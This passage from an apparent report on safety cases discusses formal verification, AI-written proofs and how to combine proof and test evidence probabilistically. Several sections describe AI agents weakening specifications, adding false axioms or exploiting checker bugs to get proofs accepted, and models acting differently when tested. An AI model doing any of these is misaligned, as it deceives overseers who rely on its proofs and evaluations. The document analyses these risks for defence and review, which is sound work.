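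Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were also at the boundary between the verified code and its surroundings. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's shim layer was written as if one call to the operating system always returned a whole request, but a call can return only part of one. Chapar's was written for a reliable network, but it sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi's proof also didn't cover memory limits. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another crashed because the code that a tool had generated from the verified program ran out of memory.

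The pieces at the boundary are usually only a few hundred lines long, so developers can test them thoroughly. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

A reader of a safety case also needs to know which version of a system has the proof. seL4's developers list the multicore version, which a data centre might well want to use, as unverified. A reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* explains that even in a verified version, much of the start-up code passes through the verification tools without anyone having proved anything about it. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick, one of seL4's developers, recommends comparing verification claims by the strength of the property proved and by how closely the model matches reality. For example, a proof that a program never divides by zero is much weaker than a proof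 that it always follows its specification.

### The tools that check the proof

IronFleet's build tool had a bug: if the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool did not detect the error message and reported success. It would then have accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. A second bug, a mismatch between software libraries, caused such a crash.

None of the three tool bugs came from the verifier's logical core. This supports the seL4 developers' view that users should worry more about the listed assumptions than about the proof checker, which has a small core and allows a separate program to recheck its work. A developer can guard against failures like IronFleet's by regularly giving the tools a false theorem and confirming that they reject it.

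### Is a proof about a program worth having?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs about programs couldn't make anyone more confident in the programs. Mathematicians make many mistakes, and one supposed proof of the four-colour theorem survived for 11 years before somebody found the flaw. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they explain it to colleagues, referees review it, and other people restate, generalise and use it. A long formal proof about a program gets none of this attention because nobody wants to read it.

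Proof checkers answer much of this objection, since nobody has to read the 200,000 lines of seL4's proof. But specifications and models still deserve trust only after people have discussed and used them. Keles observes that CompCert and seL4 went through extensive peer review and that other researchers built verified systems on top of them, which is close to the process De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs could never have.

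The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988): even in theory, proof cannot be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program on a computer is part of a physical system, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical system will behave.

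Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said that researchers in the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, had expressed that idea, and that he objected only to people pursuing verification in the false belief that it could provide such a guarantee. By then the two sides disagreed about little that would affect a safety case.

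Ladkin (2019) offers a quick refutation of Fetzer in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it. This shows that verifying a real program is possible in principle, but the proof would be worthless as evidence because such a specification rules nothing out.

Paulson (2025) gives a better answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Every simplifying assumption needs some justification, but not necessarily a proof. According to Paulson, Fetzer's argument therefore succeeds only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely.

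On this view, a proof is valuable because it narrows doubt to a list of assumptions that people can inspect. Any line of an unverified kernel might contain the fatal bug, but verified code can violate a proved property only if it has a bug and the specification, the tools or the other assumptions contain a matching mistake. The seL4 developers report no violations of the functional specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, while they have found small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own account, but outside researchers saw the same pattern in CompCert and the three distributed systems.

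The argument is weaker if the list of assumptions is incomplete. The KRACK attack and Verdi's memory problem both came from assumptions that people hadn't recognised as risky or hadn't noticed. A developer can test a listed assumption or record it as a possible defeater, but not one that nobody has thought of. The developer therefore still needs outside attackers and deliberate attempts to break the system after the proof is complete.

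Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. For the daily-limit program, the safety case could include the claim that the program's comparison is correct for every allowed value of `sent` and `request`, assuming a correct compiler and processor. It should separately list the evidence that `sent` is accurate, including after a restart.

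## Proofs written by AI and who checks them

seL4's proof took 20 person-years, and for a long time this kind of cost was the main objection to formal verification. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools, now write proofs of that size in weeks. A proof checker treats their proofs like anyone else's. But an AI system may also have written the specification, the mathematical model and even the program, and the checker can't tell whether any of them is what people wanted.

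### How an agent produces a proof

Someone first chooses what to verify, such as the daily-limit program. A person or an agent writes the specification in the language of a proof checker, and the agent attempts a proof. If the checker rejects the proof, its error message shows where the proof failed, and the agent tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers this an ideal job for a language model because it doesn't matter how much nonsense the model produces. The checker rejects every invalid proof, and the agent needs only one that works.

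Suppose the agent starts with the faulty first version of the program. The checker will reject any proof, because the theorem is false. The agent could then fix the bug by subtracting instead of adding, or hide it by adding an assumption to the specification that `sent + request` is always below 2^64. The checker would accept a proof in either case. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

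The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend shows how much an accepted proof can be weakened by letting the agent change the specification. As a made-up example, suppose that an agent delivers an accepted proof 95% of the time when the program is correct, and 30% of the time when the program is faulty but the agent can quietly change the specification. The weight of the evidence is the difference between these rates divided by their sum, which is 0.65 / 1.25, or 0.52. If the agent has to prove that the program meets a fixed and correct specification, it can succeed with a faulty program only by exploiting a flaw in the checker or the model, and the weight is close to 1. The two accepted proofs could look equally impressive in a safety case.

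Some teams tell the agent not to change the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude wrote the theorem statements, main definitions and proofs for the cryptographic protocol VEIL, working from the paper that describes the protocol. Claude had written instructions never to change a definition or statement unless somebody asked. This rule is sensible, but an agent can break it, so someone still has to compare the final statements with the approved ones.

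### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided much of this problem by starting from existing tests. All 123 libraries in their project are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library. A tool feeds it huge numbers of strings, and a crash or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer expects always to hold) reveals a bug.

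EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how 239 fuzz tests became specifications. Passing a fuzz test means the program exited normally on every string the tool tried. The corresponding specification requires a normal exit on every string under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

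The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Reading all the proofs at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 17 years.

The conversion from test to specification was automatic, so a reviewer can examine the conversion method once instead of studying 239 separate specifications. Claude also had little freedom to choose an easier property to prove.

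The property is weak, though. The faulty daily-limit program would satisfy it, because that program gives wrong answers to some requests but always exits normally. A fuzz test would catch the wrong answers only if somebody had included an assertion about the true total. Proofs of this kind are still useful for a program like the gateway, since an attacker who can trigger a memory error may be able to take over the program and ignore all its rules.

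OpenNET reports that the attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made it write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Claude wrote patches, so some of the proofs are about the patched code. A data centre that still runs the unpatched version of such a library can't rely on the proof.

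The guarantee has other limits, which a safety case would have to record:

- Each program runs as a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time. A fault like the one with two simultaneous transfer requests is out of scope.
- Each program is a single file with all its libraries built in. Many real programs load some of their libraries when they start.
- Linux behaves as the mathematical model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.
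- The compiled code is for RISC-V processors, whereas most data-centre servers use x86 or ARM chips. A compiler would produce different instructions for those, and might make a mistake that it didn't make for RISC-V.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a Linux process running a complete x86 program. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. The project uses frontier models guided by human experts.

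Anthropic's project also included two stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's public specification. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. OpenNET reports that this interpreter and CPython, the usual one, gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and that the remaining differences, which would number around 850, were known edge cases. This comparison is valuable because it tests the proof's assumptions. If the new interpreter provably follows the formal description, any disagreement with CPython must come from the description or from something else in the trusted base.

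### The Signal proofs

Google DeepMind tried to verify a more demanding kind of property. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri give the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million.

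The proofs concern only a harness, a small program built to exercise the part of Signal's code that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The rest of Signal's library, libsignal, is outside the proofs, as are the phone it runs on and the person using it.

A proof about compiled code can catch mistakes that a proof about a protocol can miss, such as the counter reset behind the KRACK attack. Compiled code includes any instructions that reset a counter, so the prover can't leave them out.

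The hard part is deciding what to prove. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), the proofs show that the code has the security properties the team specified. "Nobody else can read the messages" is much less clear than "the program exits normally", because its meaning depends on what the attacker can do. For example, the attacker might be able to delay and repeat messages, or might already have stolen the keys from one of the phones. The specification has to settle these points, and anyone using the result needs to find out how. The proofs also have to assume that the underlying encryption is hard to break, because a proof about code can't show this. DeepMind has published the proof files, so outsiders can inspect them.

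### True theorems that don't help

A specification can go wrong in several ways without the checker objecting. All four of these theorems are true of the *faulty* daily-limit program:

1. The program always answers either "allow" or "refuse".
2. If `sent + request` is below 2^64, the program allows the request exactly when the true sum is at most `L`.
3. If `sent` is both at most `L` and greater than `L`, the program never exceeds the limit.
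4. The program allows a request exactly when the sum that the machine computes is at most `L`.

The first theorem is about something unimportant. The second excludes by assumption the only requests that cause trouble. The third is vacuous because no number can meet its condition, so it would also be true of a program that allowed everything. The fourth only restates the code, including the bug.

Vacuous theorems are the easiest to detect. A reviewer can ask the agent to prove that at least one case meets all the conditions, which is impossible for the third theorem. The fourth is harder to detect, because breaking the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did, would not expose it. Any change to the comparison would break its match with the specification, so the specification would look strict. The reviewer needs some cases for which a person has decided the right answer without looking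 at the code. For example, if the program has sent 300 million bytes, it should refuse a request for 2^64 − 1 more, but the fourth specification requires it to allow the request.

AI systems make these mistakes in practice. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark, FaithformBench, which includes the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI system Kimina translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the theorem became vacuous and therefore provable. All the specially trained translation systems in the study made silent corrections of this kind, and the ones that did best on correct statements made the most.

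Another benchmark, SysMoBench, gives some reason to doubt that frontier models do better than those specialised systems. Its developers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of data consistent in etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially the textbook model from the paper that introduced the Raft protocol. The model passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the frontier models tested, the formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

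In a third study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. So at least about a third of the translations that compiled did not mean the same thing as the original. Having another AI system review the specification helps, but not enough to show that it is correct. In a study of specifications for programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

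People also write bad specifications. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that a formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. The series presents one side of a public dispute over the company Cryspen's cryptographic code. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed the discrepancy, but the project's settings made the verification tool accept that part without checking it, while a status page listed it as verified.

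### Hidden axioms and unsound checkers

The Cryspen dispute shows why a reviewer must also check what a proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. An agent stuck on the faulty daily-limit program could leave the specification untouched and add an axiom that the machine's sum always equals the true sum. That axiom is false, and a checker's logic allows anything to be derived from a falsehood, including the specification.

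Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean's reference manual explains how to read the list. Three standard axioms are harmless. An entry called `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing, because `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step. `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relied on running compiled code, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base. Any other entry is an axiom that somebody added.

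An added axiom can be legitimate. In an online discussion among Lean users (*Zulip Chat Archive*), Rute (2025) accepts that an author might want to assume an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but thinks each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In a safety case, such an axiom should appear as a claim that needs its own evidence.

Listing the axioms doesn't protect against a proof designed to deceive. Building a Lean project can run its author's code, which might interfere with the computer or change how Lean interprets the theorem. Rute also mentions that an AI system might exploit a soundness bug, a flaw that makes Lean accept a proof of something false. Such tricks were rare up to December 2025. But the danger is greater with agents than with people, because an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is in effect also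 searching for flaws in the checker.

A tool called comparator deals with these risks. Lean's manual recommends it for high-stakes situations such as proof competitions with large prizes and work with unaligned AI. It works as follows:

1. Somebody writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment and leaves the proof blank. This file is the "challenge".
2. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little harm.
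3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data and replays every step of the proof in a kernel.
5. It accepts the result only if the agent proved the theorem in the challenge, using only axioms on an approved list.

A user can add a second kernel, nanoda, for the fourth step, according to Lean's package site. A false proof would then have to pass both kernels. Comparator is fairly new, and an older copy of its documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, warned that nobody had independently tested how well it withstands malicious input.

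Anthropic used a comparator for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. This is about the best possible case for a comparator, because mathematicians agreed on the statement centuries ago, it fits on one line, and other people had already written it in Lean.

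There is no standard statement of what a data centre's gateway should do. If an agent writes that statement too, comparator will confirm only that the agent proved what it chose to prove. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* calls generating challenge files from an AI system's output "an easy trap", since the tool only works as intended if the challenge is trustworthy. The trap is especially relevant to the transfer claim, because a developer would naturally use its best model to verify the gateway, and this may be the model whose weights the gateway protects. A good checker means the developer doesn't have to trust the model to write correct proofs, but if the model is the sole author of the specification, the developer would have to trust it completely in that role.

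Comparator also doesn't check software that the theorem doesn't mention. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct without human help. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a fuzz test of lean-zip that found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs use. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the test's total of 105 million runs, which found no memory errors in the application code. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that people had verified by hand.

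### What is left of the cost objection

Proofs clearly take much less human work than they used to. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company Category Labs, reports that in July 2025 its staff spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The company would not be surprised if agents now did more than 95% of this automatically, leaving about a day of human work. The Fermat proof, a far larger job, took a team of agents a little under two weeks and about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write.

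Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that the difficulty would move to defining the specification, and Tolmach and Klaus say that it now has. Both sources are right that making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to judge. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the important property is that items come out in order, that no part of the program gets stuck, or that memory stays intact. They also have to decide what happens if the computer runs out of memory. An AI system can suggest answers, but the people responsible for the queue will have to deal with the consequences.

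The total effort still falls, though. Some specifications already exist, such as fuzz tests and the public document for zlib. Faster proofs also make it easier to improve a specification. When a proof took years, changing one line of the specification could mean months of extra work, which discouraged revisions. With agents, a reviewer who suspects a gap can ask for a proof that the specification rules out a particular disaster, and might have an answer the next day. The developer can also redo the proof whenever an engineer updates the gateway, which weakens one of the defeaters in the argument tree.

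Attempting a proof can uncover bugs even if the final theorem is of little use. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked an AI model to formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a good result for bug-finding, but not proof that the software is correct, because nobody had established that the formal model matched the code.

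A safety case reviewer should therefore not be impressed by the number or length of the proofs. If an agent wrote the proof about the gateway, the reviewer should spend most of their time inspecting the specification. The specification might fill only a page or two, so the reviewer can read all of it if somebody on the team is fluent in Lean or Rocq. Kleppmann points out that reading specifications still takes expertise.

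The reviewer should also ask for the history of the specification. If it changed after the agent began work, the developer should explain each change, because an added assumption may show where the agent ran into a bug. Failed proof attempts are also informative. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of programs that Claude could not verify alongside some of its successful proofs. If a developer's agents proved nine properties of the gateway and gave up on a tenth, the reviewer should find out what the tenth was before crediting the developer with the other nine.

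## Putting numbers on proof and test evidence

A safety case for the gateway includes a proof, test reports, inspections and expert judgements, and whoever approves it has to weigh them together. One way is to give each item a probability. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how much a test record without failures can show, and it is less than most people expect.

### How far testing can go

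Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* at which it reaches 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about one in a thousand.

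A common target for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the target isn't absurdly strict. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a developer must keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in ten million. Showing that by testing alone would take 30 million years without a catastrophe.

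Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered the shortcut of extrapolating from how quickly debugging improves a program. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the rarest bugs take longest to appear.

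Another option is to start with confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Anyone who expects much more than that must have had confidence in the program before the test began. A developer's track record can justify only a little of this confidence. If a method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, the same reasoning gives it an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the eleventh.

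A proof could justify a stronger belief. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. The comparison in the daily-limit program now looks like such a problem, though the data centre as a whole does not.

### Trials that an opponent chooses

The 3/*n* bound applies only if testers draw their trials at random from the same mix of inputs that the program will receive in use. For the gateway, this would mean replaying ordinary customer traffic. At a million requests a day, three billion hours of traffic comes to about 125 trillion requests. The daily-limit comparison is so simple that a fast computer might run it a billion times a second and finish in a day and a half.

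The faulty first version of the program would pass all of these tests, because ordinary customers never ask for anything close to 2^64 bytes. The bound would be correct for customers, who would almost never see a failure. But a thief who knew about the bug could exploit it with one request, so the failure rate against this thief is 100%. No amount of customer traffic could have revealed that rate.

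Hiring attackers is a better test, but we can't put their results into the 3/*n* formula either. Ten failed attempts by the same team aren't ten independent trials, since the team may be missing the same idea every time.

A model that behaves differently when tested causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 trials to see whether the model tries to send out its own weights, and it never does. If a dangerous model would recognise the trials and behave well in them, the record would be clean whether or not the model is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence then gives the clean record a weight of zero, however many trials the developer runs.

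A proof that covers every input holds no matter who chooses the input. An opponent can still look for a case where one of its assumptions is false, so the developer has to estimate the probability that such a case exists.

### The probability of perfection

The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that a component will never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, judge failure by what the specification should have said. A program that follows a bad specification is therefore not perfect in their sense, so a valid proof makes perfection more likely but does not guarantee it.

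The probability that a program is perfect is useful because it doesn't shrink as the program runs for longer. If we are 99% sure that a program is perfect, we can be at least 99% sure that it will run for the next hour, or the next billion hours, without a failure. A program that fails once in a million hours on average has only about a 37% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and almost no chance of running for ten million.

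*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, examines how failure-free running can raise the probability that a program is perfect. As an invented example, suppose we start out 90% sure that a program is perfect and think that a flawed version would fail once in a thousand demands. A flawed version would then have only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 demands without failing, so if the program does handle them, the probability that it is flawed should fall from 10% to about 0.5%. But if a flawed version would fail only once in a billion demands, the same record leaves that probability at almost exactly 10%. Testing mostly rules out flaws that cause frequent failures, so the proof has to deal with the rarer ones.

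Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put the chance that very thoroughly verified software is imperfect between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. They admit that nobody has experience making such estimates, so they use the cautious end of the range in their main example.

### Two channels, one tested and one verified

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system has two separate channels, each of which can shut the reactor down. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. That channel was allowed to fail on up to one demand in a thousand. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might claim that its design has no faults.

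If both channels were ordinary software that failed once in a thousand demands, they would fail together more often than once in a million demands, the rate given by multiplying the two. This is because some demands are harder than others. When one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed that they don't fail independently.

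Reasoning about perfection avoids this problem. Let *p*_A be the probability that the tested channel fails on a randomly selected demand, and *p*_B the probability that the verified channel is imperfect.

1. If the verified channel is perfect, the system can't fail, because one working channel is enough.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the tested channel does.
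3. The system then fails only if the tested channel fails on this demand and the verified channel is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the verified channel, not something that varies between demands. If we already know *p*_A, learning that the verified channel is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether the tested channel will fail on this demand. We can therefore multiply.

The probability of system failure is at most *p*_A × *p*_B. If *p*_A is 10^−3 and *p*_B is 10^−2, it is at most 10^−5. Showing this by testing the verified channel alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, whereas here the developer needs only modest confidence in the proof.

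The result holds only if the channels share almost no equipment and either can make the system safe without the other. The demands must also be random, and the tests of the first channel must resemble them. If the verified channel fails even once during its final assessment, that disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must replace the whole channel. The second channel also adds another way for the reactor to shut down when nothing is wrong.

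In practice, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the job. If they did, *p*_A is 10^−2 and *p*_B is 10^−1, and otherwise both are practically zero. The averages are still 10^−3 and 10^−2, but the average of the product is 0.1 × 10^−2 × 10^−1 = 10^−4, which is ten times the product of the averages.

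Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability *C* that a fault affects both channels. They assume that any such fault is certain to make the system fail, so the total probability of failure is about *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. They suggest a *C* of 10^−5, which is also the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for such faults. The total is then about 2 × 10^−5, twice the original figure. If better tests and a better proof lowered both *p*_A and *p*_B to 10^−4, their product would fall to 10^−8, but the total would still be just above 10^−5.

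Shared faults do happen. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft had chosen the one it rated healthier, but that computer could no longer send commands. Another device monitored the fuel, but the aircraft ignored its low-fuel warning unless both computers had failed. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the designers' mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy had disabled both the pumping and the warning.

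We can instead avoid *C* if we "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If we are 95% sure that *p*_A is below 10^−4 and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 10^−4, we can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^−8. This holds even if the two doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15% chance that we know nothing useful.

The data centre could use the same design, with a verified limiter and a separate, tested traffic monitor that can each cut the outgoing link. The two-channel bound would apply to accidental overloads. But a thief who has found a way past the monitor can use it every time, so *p*_A is 1 and the bound rises from 10^−5 to 10^−2. Almost all the remaining protection comes from the belief that the limiter is perfect. The assumption in step 2, that an imperfect channel fails at the worst possible moment, is also no longer pessimistic, because a thief who knows of both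 flaws will use them together.

### Adding up the doubts in the transfer claim

We can apply the same kind of arithmetic to the claim that weights leave only through the transfer service. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the developer has a proof about the gateway and sees four ways in which the claim could still be false:

- The specification is wrong: 0.02.
- The mathematical model doesn't match the real gateway: 0.01.
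- The proof is unsound: 0.001.
- There is a route out of the building that the proof doesn't cover: 0.05.

The chance that at least one of these doubts is true is at most the sum of their probabilities, 0.081, whether or not they are related. If they were independent, the chance would be about 0.079, and if the less likely ones were true only when the most likely one was, it would be 0.05. The sum covers only the doubts on the list, so a fifth way for weights to leave would need its own probability.

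Improving the proof would hardly help. Replacing the proof checker with a flawless one would reduce the total only from 0.081 to 0.080. Looking for other routes would help far more. Suppose hired attackers search for six months with access to the source code and have a 10% chance of missing a route that exists. If they find nothing, the chance that another route exists falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, and the total falls to about 0.036.

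The proof was still very valuable. Without it, the developer might have put the chance of an exploitable bug in the gateway's code at 0.3, for a total of 0.35 including the other routes. The proof replaced the 0.3 with three smaller doubts that add up to 0.031. Perfecting the proof would be much less valuable, because it could lower the total by at most another 0.031.

### What proof and testing found on SHOLIS

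Few real projects record enough data to replace such guesses. SHOLIS, a system that advises British naval crews on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, is a partial exception. Its developers used both proof and testing on a large scale and counted the faults found in each phase. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) report 330 faults over the project's 19 person-years of work.

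The team wrote a specification in the formal language Z and about 150 proofs of its properties, for instance that an operation always had a defined result. They then wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, and proved about 9,000 smaller statements about the code, 6,800 of them automatically. *Fault Breakdown*, a slide about the project, gives the results for each phase. The last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort.

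| Phase | Share of faults | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |

Most of the other faults were found during design and coding. An earlier conference paper by King et al. gives slightly different percentages, which change the order of some of the smaller phases, so only the large differences in the last column are meaningful.

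Proofs about the specification came first, when there were still many faults to find, which probably makes them look more effective than they were. A fairer comparison is with another team that was studying the same specification at the same time to write tests for the finished system. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four.

The code proofs were at a disadvantage because much of the unit testing had already taken place. King and colleagues examined a sample of the faults found by unit testing and concluded that proof would have caught them too. The code proofs mostly found rare problems such as numerical overflow, but they also revealed a path through the program that broke one of its safety rules. A developer then put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

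Testing found faults that these proofs could not. Two small but critical calculations had rounding errors that the tools' mathematical model couldn't represent. Many of the faults found in system validation tests were in the original requirements or in their translation into Z. In the transfer claim, the rounding errors correspond to a model mismatch, and the faults in the requirements and translation correspond to a wrong specification. SHOLIS therefore supports treating these as separate doubts that a proof doesn't remove.

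A developer should be careful about applying these results to proofs written by AI. King and colleagues classify 32 faults from one type of specification proof. In ten cases, the proof could have been completed, but the engineer noticed that the specification was wrong or incomplete, having had to understand it thoroughly to write the proof. If an agent writes the proof, no person gains this understanding, and the developer loses one of the best ways of finding a bad specification unless somebody studies the specification separately.

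King and colleagues didn't analyse how serious the faults were, and they warn that one project can't settle the question. The results are also old, and Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, pointed out that formal techniques had progressed since SHOLIS. Most importantly, the project counted the faults people found, but a probability of perfection depends on whether any remain.

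### Numerical confidence in a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a frontier AI safety case, which argues that a model can't help with cyberattacks. They looked at one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer could notice a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days, and they switch the model off within one more day.

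As an illustration, they assigned these sub-claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They also assigned probabilities to four side claims, then combined all seven numbers by two methods from Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the seven components are independent. It gave a confidence of 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts, as in the transfer example, and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts added up to more than 1, so this method gave a confidence of zero.

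The two methods give much closer results when confidence in every component is high. To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, both require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such numbers for claims about future attacks, and a full safety case would contain many more components.

The argument tree for the transfer claim has ten leaves. If we ignore doubt about the steps between them and divide a total doubt of 5% equally, each leaf can have 0.5%. If the one leaf that rests on proof were completely certain, the other nine could have about 0.56% each, so the tests, inspections and judgements behind them would need to be almost as reliable as before.

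Barrett and colleagues also found that, with these methods, adding a claim that had been overlooked lowers the calculated confidence even though it improves the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the author to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. They also list independence as an assumption of both methods. The sum of doubts doesn't need that assumption, though it can be far too pessimistic when doubts overlap. In their example, the same team and budget might support all three sub-claims, so one staffing problem could cause several failures.

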